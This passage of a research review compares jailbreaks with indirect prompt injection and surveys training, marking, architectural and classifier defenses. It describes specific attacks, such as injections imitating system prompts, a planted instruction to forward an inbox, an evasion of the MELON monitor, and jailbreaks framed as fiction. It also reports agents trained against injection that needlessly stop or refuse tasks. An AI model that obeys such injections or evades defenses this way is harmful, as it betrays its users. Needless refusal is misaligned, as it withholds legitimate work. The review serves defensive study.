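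They also say that adding the policy made the trained model substantially safer, so training alone can't account for all of the improvement. Their discussion doesn't establish whether the trained model was safer than the original when neither had a policy. The conversations also weren't necessarily jailbreaks, since a user can make a borderline request without disguising it. And a few of the training rules, such as bans on swearing and on giving out personal data, already resembled a safety policy.

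A general reluctance to comply probably doesn't explain the improvement. When Guo and colleagues trained the model without the tasks that penalize needless refusals, its safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score on the safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. So reluctance can raise a safety score, but the version trained on all the tasks was safer than the original and no less helpful on those tests.

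### Labeling every token

The role labels in a model's input normally appear only at the start of each message. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, instead attached a label to every token. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Wu and colleagues added a second list that depends only on whether the token came from the system, the user, outside data or the model itself:

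input = token embedding + source embedding

The model learns the four source embeddings during fine-tuning, along with its other weights. An attacker who convincingly imitates a user's message inside a document can't change the label, because the software assigns it.

Source embeddings are a useful test because they help even when the training data contains no attacks. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions, then tested it on indirect injections containing an instruction to print the word "hacked". The request is harmless, so refusal training shouldn't matter. The model resisted 50.6% of the attacks on average with special delimiters around the data, and 66.4% with source embeddings. Against the most effective of the four attacks, resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%.

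They then ran a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B and added a jailbreak test, which combined harmful requests with jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. The training data contained no such requests. In the version trained on ordinary conversations, the source embeddings improved resistance in all six categories of harmful request, by up to 18%. The same model answered about 10% more of a set of harmless requests, so it hadn't just become more cautious.

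This is probably the best evidence that marking who is speaking helps against both attacks. But the benchmark's default system prompt forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content. If the jailbreak tests used that prompt, the source embeddings may have helped only by making the model give the system message more weight, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The gain against jailbreaks also depended on the training data, and there was little or none in a version trained on extra examples of following system prompts. Wu and colleagues say the method offers limited protection against jailbreaks that adapt to the model.

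### A defense that made another attack easier

Training against injections can also backfire. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with a method called SecAlign to resist indirect injection. For each input that contains an injection, SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that does what the user asked over one that obeys the attacker. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PIPETTE* that the training injections came from templates or were designed by hand. Meta-SecAlign also has a separate role for untrusted material.

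Nellessen and Kachman tested this model against their agent-to-agent attack. The attacking agent writes in the user's role and asks for things the target would normally refuse, such as a customer's social security number. This is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection hidden in data, though it isn't quite a jailbreak because the attacker is an outsider. The table compares the attack's success rates with those He and colleagues measured on the same pair of models, using a program that keeps rewriting an indirect injection until it works.

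| Attack | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against Meta-SecAlign-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection, rewritten up to 248 times | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Conversation with an attacker given only a hostile prompt | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Conversation with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 39.2% |

The defense helped a little against the indirect injections, although the difference was only two tasks out of 40. It made the model much more vulnerable to both conversational attackers. Llama refused the trained attacker 58.5% of the time and Meta-SecAlign only 18.0%, so more skillful tool use doesn't fully explain Meta-SecAlign's greater vulnerability.

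Nellessen and Kachman suggest that heavy training against one attack weakened the model's general caution. Another possibility is that SecAlign taught the model to do whatever the user asks, which is the right behavior when an attack is hidden in a document but the wrong one when the user is the attacker.

This result comes from one small model and an unusual attack, though. The attacker was trained against a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, and learned to send short commands written like system instructions. Nellessen and Kachman also ran Meta-SecAlign without its separate role for untrusted material, because many applications would deploy it that way. An application that used this role could have put the outsider's messages there, and the defensive training might then have applied. The experiment shows that resistance to injections doesn't guarantee resistance to a hostile conversation, but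 it doesn't show how often improving one weakens the other.

### Refusals that don't carry over to agents

Refusal training often fails to carry over from chatbots to agents, even when the user asks for something harmful directly. Nellessen and Kachman cite 2024 work by Kumar and colleagues as early evidence of this, along with a later study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Jailbreak training may therefore not stop an agent from carrying out injections, even harmful ones.

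Rodríguez and colleagues found the same problem in all eight open models they tested with tools. If a model stops refusing a request when it is given tools, we can't rely on its refusal training to block the same request in an email.

### What jailbreak training teaches

The reverse experiment would be to train a model only against jailbreaks and test it on harmless indirect injections. Han and colleagues' training method shows why jailbreak training may not protect much against these injections.

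They start with two copies of a model, a student that learns and a teacher that stays fixed. The student reads a disguised harmful request and writes an answer. The teacher reads the plain request, which it would refuse, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. If x is the plain request, w(x) the disguised one, and y the next token, training reduces the difference:

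log P_student(y | w(x)) − log P_teacher(y | x)

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer already written. A positive difference means the student gives that token a higher probability than the teacher does, so training makes the token less likely. After training on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, the models resisted about 99% of jailbreaks for new requests, even when the attacker had trained against each model separately.

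Training on jailbreak examples teaches a model to recognize disguised harmful requests. It doesn't teach the model whose instructions to follow, so the model doesn't learn to ignore a harmless request in a web page.

The same kind of training can work against injections if the examples are different. He et al. tested SecOPD, a defense in which the teacher reads a clean document and the student reads the same document with an injection added. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 70% to 30%. The same training method can therefore be used against both jailbreaks and indirect injections, even if training on one doesn't protect against the other.

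The right response also differs, since refusing is enough against a jailbreak but not against an injection. One of the rewards that He and colleagues use for training against injections makes this explicit. Let U be 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is:

reward = U × (1 − A)

An agent that refuses to continue scores 0, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker. So even if training against jailbreaks did carry over to injections, it might produce an agent that stops the attack by abandoning the user's task whenever an email looks suspicious.

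Injection training can also teach agents to give up. After He et al. fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of correct behavior under attack, the share of tasks it completed with no attack present fell from 40.2% to about 16%. They suspect the model had started refusing or stopping early whenever a document contained something phrased as a command.

### When more attacks make a weaker defense

Training against indirect injections doesn't always protect a model even from other indirect injections. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one. They were not necessarily easier to hijack than agents with no such training.

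In a comparison by He and colleagues, two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained models on the injections from RL-Hammer, PISmith, or their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, then tested each trained model against three attacks it had not been trained on. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of those three attacks against each model.

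| Model and type of training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on examples | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on examples | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four cases, but only the first difference is large. The test had 40 tasks, so each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and the other differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks. As Zorz notes, the researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks.

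He and colleagues think both older attackers kept reusing a few tricks. Once an attacker learns to tell an agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that claim. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding variety, but the attacker learned to earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To encourage real variety, PIPETTE-Red uses a language model to describe how each successful injection works, breaks these descriptions into a small set of basic strategies, and gives the attacker an extra reward for successes that don't fit the known strategies. It collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the best protection in every row of the table, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Variety is a plausible explanation for the better protection, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because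 the collections also differed in size and sampling.

Training against injections is less likely to protect broadly against jailbreaks when the set of injections is narrow. A model that was trained on thousands of injections and still follows a new one has probably learned to recognize particular tricks. It might also recognize a jailbreak that uses one of those tricks, but it would have little protection against other jailbreaks.

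### Authority, content or familiar tricks

Whether protection carries over seems to depend on which of three things the model learns:

| What the model learns | Effect on jailbreaks | Effect on harmless indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions have authority | Helps if a safety policy outranks the user and the model sees that the request breaks it | Helps |
| Which requests are harmful | Helps | Little or no effect |
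| What familiar attacks look like | Helps against jailbreaks that use the same tricks | Helps against injections that use the same tricks |

Training can teach a model a mixture of recognizing familiar tricks and judging instructions by their authority, and a test score alone often can't show which it learned. The jailbreak result from Wallace and colleagues looks most like recognizing familiar tricks, since the model refused the jailbreaks even though they had the authority of the system message. The gains that Guo and colleagues found look more like judging by authority, because they trained the model on harmless rules and then gave it a safety policy to apply.

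Moving an instruction without changing its wording helps show whether a model is responding to the instruction's authority or just recognizing familiar tricks. Wang and colleagues' swap test did this for direct prompt injection, and their fine-tuned model failed it.

Training a model on which instructions have authority can still leave large gaps. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b on the instruction hierarchy, yet the rewriting attack of He and colleagues hijacked it in 92.5% of their 40 tasks. Their full PIPETTE defense cut this to 10%. It trains the agent on varied attacks and teaches it to make two checks in its written reasoning before it acts. The agent looks for instructions in the latest tool result, then checks whether each planned action serves a goal the user authorized. It can use information from tool results to pursue that goal, but it can't adopt a new goal on their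 authority.

The checks don't depend on whether the attacker's request is harmful, so they apply to an injection that asks for an extra link as well as one that asks for the whole inbox. But they wouldn't stop a typical jailbreak. A user who asks for a phishing email has authorized it, and writing the email serves the user's goal. To refuse, the agent would also have to check the request against a safety policy.

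## Do filters, prompt markings and system designs work against both?

Developers can also defend a model without teaching it to resist particular attacks. They can mark untrusted text, restrict what an agent can do after reading it, or screen text with a separate classifier. If jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections share a remedy, some of these measures should work against both, even though most were designed for only one.

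### Marking the user's message as data

Spotlighting means marking untrusted text and instructing the model to treat it as data. It suits indirect injections because the software can separate a fetched email from the user's request. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried it on jailbreaks. They marked the entire message because a hostile user writes all of it, leaving no separate untrusted part to mark.

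The experiment used 300 harmful behaviors from HarmBench and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the fixed test, each model got one HarmBench prompt per behavior. In the adaptive test, a third model wrote the prompts and had up to ten attempts at each behavior. The table gives the attack success rates. The "self-reminder" is a note after the user's message that tells the model to decline harmful requests and not to follow instructions embedded in the message.

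| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |

Spotlighting clearly helped, but probably by making the models more cautious rather than by separating instructions from data. With spotlighting, Qwen refused only 12.4% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 9.6% without it, and Llama refused 13.6%, compared with 8.0%. The models apparently still took instructions from the marked text, because if they had treated the whole message as data, they would have had no request to answer.

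Two other injection defenses make little sense against a jailbreak because both repeat the user's request, which in a jailbreak is the attack. Before repeating it, escape-deletion adds characters that simulate deleting the attacker's text, and fake-completion adds a made-up reply saying that the task is finished. On Qwen, escape-deletion left the jailbreak success rate unchanged at 34.0%, and two versions of fake-completion had rates of 36.7% and 38.0%.

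Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that these methods do nothing against jailbreaks, but their Llama results don't fit that conclusion. Escape-deletion cut the rate from 21.7% to 12.3%, a drop too large to be chance, and the two versions of fake-completion cut it to 16.3% and 15.0%. Just paraphrasing the user's message cut it to 13.7%. Llama may refuse more often whenever a prompt looks unusual. If so, some of spotlighting's apparent benefit doesn't come from marking data.

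Spotlighting and the self-reminder had looked equally good on Llama, but in the adaptive test, attacks with ten attempts succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting. The researchers suggest that an attacker can more easily argue a model out of treating text as data than out of a safety obligation. This would fit the idea that a model has to judge a text's content to resist a jailbreak but its source to resist an injection. The evidence is weak, though, because the two defenses did about equally well on Qwen and the self-reminder also mentions embedded instructions.

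Most of the attacker's advantage came from having more attempts. When Qwen had no defense, an attacker that never saw its replies succeeded on 70 of 100 sampled behaviors, compared with 72 for an attacker that saw them.

### Labels inside the model

Spotlighting works only if the model heeds an instruction about the marked text. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, instead build the marking into the network. Their software assigns each token to one of four "rings":

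- Ring 0 is the system prompt.
- Ring 1 is the model's own earlier output.
- Ring 2 is the user's input and other trusted text.
- Ring 3 is untrusted text from outside.

Like the source embeddings that Wu and colleagues used, this design adds a learned signal for the source to each token. It also changes attention. A transformer decides how much token j should influence token i by computing a score, and Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two tokens' rings:

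score(i, j) = content match(i, j) + B(ring of i, ring of j)

B starts out strongly negative when a token from the user or the model attends to Ring 3, and zero for every other pair. Each token's share of attention is proportional to e^score. Suppose a token from the user and a token from a web page have equal scores, so each gets half of the attention. Adding a B of −10 to the web page token's score would cut that token's share to e⁻¹⁰ / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.005%. An attacker can't avoid this penalty by rewording the injection, because the penalty depends on the label.

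Injections from three sets that differed from the training examples succeeded against Llama 3 8B at most 0.03% of the time, compared with 17% to 24% for the original model. When the researchers set B to zero, the rates rose to between 68% and 90%. Two attacks optimized with full access to the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time.

The researchers then took jailbreak prompts from a public collection and placed them in Ring 3, with an ordinary task in the other rings. The original Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models produced harmful content for 8.4%, 37.3% and 41.0% of these prompts, respectively. With the new design, the rate was 0% for all three. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that their defense generalizes to jailbreaks.

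The 0% result shows that the design suppresses untrusted text whatever it contains, including harmful requests. The experiment didn't test jailbreaks by a user, because putting the prompts in the untrusted ring turned them into indirect injections that happened to ask for something harmful. A user's jailbreak enters through Ring 2, where B imposes no such penalty and the researchers want the model to behave as before. Developers could move users to Ring 3, but then the model could barely read anyone's requests.

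This also makes the design hard to use against injections. The researchers acknowledge that it suppresses legitimate text in Ring 3 as thoroughly as it suppresses an attack. In their training examples, the document was in Ring 2 and only the planted instruction was in Ring 3. Real software can identify that an email came from a stranger, but not which sentence is the attack. If it put the whole email in Ring 3, the assistant would struggle to summarize it.

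### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Database programmers keep commands and data separate with parameterized queries. The programmer writes the command with blanks in it, and whatever a stranger types can only fill a blank.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have such a fix. Training, marking and detection are all attempts to impose a distinction between commands and data on a system that doesn't inherently make one.

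In an NCSC post, David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the post calls language models "inherently confusable". It therefore advises developers to limit the damage by using ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. For example, it recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't forward the inbox, because the stranger can't.

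This rule doesn't stop a typical jailbreak, because the text comes from the user and the assistant already has the user's privileges. Even if language models had an equivalent of parameterized queries, a request for a phishing email would still come from the user and correctly count as a command. In databases, too, parameterized queries don't stop an authorized user from deleting every record. A perfect fix for injections would therefore leave most jailbreaks working, though it would stop those that imitate a more trusted source.

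### Planning before reading

CaMeL is a prominent example of the kind of design the NCSC recommends. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published it in 2025. It builds on an idea of Willison's, which is to use one model that can act and another that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. It never sees any untrusted text.
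2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores the answer as a variable, which the privileged model can use in the program but can't read.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

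Suppose a customer asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's mail. The privileged model might write:

```
mail = read_inbox("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these emails", mail)
show_user(summary)
```

One of the emails tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. This may completely fool the quarantined model, but the inbox isn't forwarded, because that model can't send email and the program has no step that sends anything.

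Now suppose the customer asks for a phishing message disguised as a scene in a play. The program might be:

```
scene = quarantined_model("Write the scene the user described")
show_user(scene)
```

Every step follows from the user's request, and the program reads no untrusted text. The interpreter therefore blocks nothing, and the message gets written unless one of the models refuses. CaMeL is not designed to prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues list the user's prompt among its trusted inputs, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, also point out that CaMeL assumes the user's message is harmless.

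A policy could block some harmful actions by a user, for example by limiting how many strangers the assistant can email at once. But someone would have to write that policy with hostile users in mind, and it wouldn't stop the user from copying a message the assistant wrote and sending it some other way.

Some simpler designs do restrict users. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service chatbot that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. The paper also suggests deleting the user's message before the model writes its reply. If a customer asks for a car quote and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the message.

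The discount example is a direct prompt injection, but a chatbot limited to a fixed list of actions also can't write a phishing email or forward an inbox. This limit lets it resist all three attacks, but a general assistant can't be limited this way because it has to write whatever the user needs.

### What the guarantees leave out

CaMeL doesn't prevent every indirect injection either. In the example above, a malicious email could make the quarantined model add a link to the summary, and the customer would see it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a manager. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another step, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't check the agent's final output for this kind of tampering.

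CaMeL's quarantined model is as easy to fool as any other model, and the design only limits what happens when it is fooled. CaMeL's success against injections is therefore weak evidence about why models obey them or whether jailbreaks have the same cause.

The protection can also fail when software treats untrusted text as a user's request. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent searched a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. An instruction planted in the database could not change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The messaging agent then followed the planted instruction by also emailing the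 applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send each other instructions and data separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The fix made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss was smaller for the strongest models. CaMeL can't stop a jailbreak because it trusts whatever arrives as the user's request, and the messaging agent failed for the same reason.

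*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proofs checked by software to establish what such designs can guarantee. It compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injections can't make it reveal anything the reference agent wouldn't.

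Suppose a user tells an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that tricks the assistant into sending the calendar does not violate this standard, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar just by requesting a meeting. An email that extracts a password reset code does violate it, because the reference agent would never send the code.

Dongol proves that an agent meets the standard if it loses every tool an injection could use as soon as it first reads untrusted text, and never gets those tools back. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one tool call. Withdrawing the tools even slightly later can let the model misuse them. This protection would also stop an assistant from replying to an email after reading it.

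By this definition, a successful jailbreak isn't a security failure. The plan comes from the user's request, which Dongol assumes is trustworthy. If the user asks for a phishing email, the real agent and the reference agent both follow that plan and write the email. Because they behave identically, the real agent counts as secure.

### Screening for harm and screening for instructions

A classifier can also screen text before it reaches the model or the user. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, check the model's input and output to stop jailbreaks. Akinrele and Gowda note that it is difficult to stop attacks without blocking too many harmless requests. Injection detectors are often similar classifiers, but they look for text meant to give the model orders.

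Content filters, like refusal training, aren't designed to block injections that make harmless requests. Even detectors built for injections have difficulty detecting them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that got past a detector from the company Protect AI. The injection was a note claiming that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to also delete a certain tracking file. A real manager might write the same note, and a detector can't determine from the text alone whether the author has the authority to give that instruction.

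Akinrele and Gowda compared detectors on several kinds of prompt. They tested an off-the-shelf injection scanner from LLM Guard and several classifiers they had trained on a mix of harmful requests and injections. The table shows the share of attacks that three detectors caught when set to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | Harmful requests from HarmBench | Standard injections | Injections mixed with suspicious-looking harmless prompts |
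|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard's scanner | 20.6% | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| DeBERTa, a small language model | 52.2% | 29.3% | 60.0% |
| A classifier based on word frequencies | 27.8% | 15.5% | 54.5% |

The scanner was slightly better than DeBERTa on standard injections and much worse on harmful requests, which one might expect from a tool built for injections. But its results differed even more between the two sets of injections. It caught almost nothing when the harmless prompts contained words such as "ignore" and "system", so a detector's success depends heavily on what the harmless text looks like. DeBERTa's 60.0% is an average of three training runs whose results varied widely.

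These tests don't directly compare jailbreaks with indirect injections. The researchers describe the HarmBench prompts as harmful requests, not disguised ones, and the detectors classified every prompt without information about its source.

Checking the model's output can add some protection against jailbreaks. Bayoumi and colleagues combined spotlighting with a safety reminder, then had the model check its own answer for harm in a new conversation. On the fixed prompts, this check cut the jailbreak success rate on Qwen from 18.3% to 9.7%. With ten attempts, attackers still succeeded on 45.0% of behaviors on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. The full defense also raised refusals of harmless requests to 19.6% on Qwen and 25.6% on Llama.

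Such a check suits jailbreaks because the harmful content is visible in the answer. It is less useful against injections because a command to forward some files looks the same whether the user or a stranger asked for it. To detect the injection, a defense has to determine what prompted the command.

MELON, an injection defense that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, does this by running the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent still makes one of the same tool calls, MELON attributes that call to an instruction in the tool results. This method would miss a typical jailbreak. Replacing the user's request also removes the attack, so the harmful action should not appear in the second run.

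### Adaptive attacks against both kinds of defense

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, two mainly for jailbreaks and ten mainly for prompt injections. For each defense, they chose the kind of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. The table shows some of the results. They come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | Intended for | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
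|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds an optimized safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Injections | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Injections | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Injections | Trains the model against attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Injections | Detects attacks with a classifier | 71% |
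| MELON | Injections | Runs the agent twice | 95% |

The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. It succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked and wrote injections that told the model to behave innocently if it was only summarizing.

The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants. On selected scenarios, the participants collectively beat the defenses every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The study didn't test CaMeL or constitutional classifiers.

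Nasr and colleagues say that jailbreaks and prompt injections are instances of the same problem, which adversarial machine learning researchers have studied for a decade. This is true in a broad sense, but that problem also includes images altered to fool image classifiers. Adaptive attacks have broken many defenses for image classifiers too, although those systems don't follow instructions or refuse requests. So the fact that adaptive attacks break defenses against both jailbreaks and injections doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

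Bayes' rule makes the point more precise. Let S be the hypothesis that jailbreaks and injections exploit the same weakness, D the hypothesis that they exploit different ones, and E the finding that adaptive attacks broke both kinds of defense. Then:

P(S | E) / P(D | E) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | D)]

The last ratio measures how much the finding should change our minds. If the chance of breaking both kinds of defense were 95% under S and 90% under D, the ratio would be about 1.06. Someone who began with even odds would end up only about 51% confident that the weakness is the same.

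The successful attacks provide slightly better evidence, and they look rather different. One jailbreak that beat RPO asked for dangerous information as material for a spy thriller. One injection that beat StruQ, another defense trained against injections, imitated a system prompt. Another injection, which beat prompt sandwiching, presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before the user's. The jailbreak disguised the purpose of the request, while the injections gave the model a reason to act on text it should have ignored. But these are single examples, and the researchers had adapted each attack to a particular defense and goal.

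Researchers could learn more by taking the strategies that beat a jailbreak defense, changing only the attacker's goal, and trying them on an injection defense without further tuning. If they worked about as well as strategies developed for injections, that would be much better evidence of a shared weakness.
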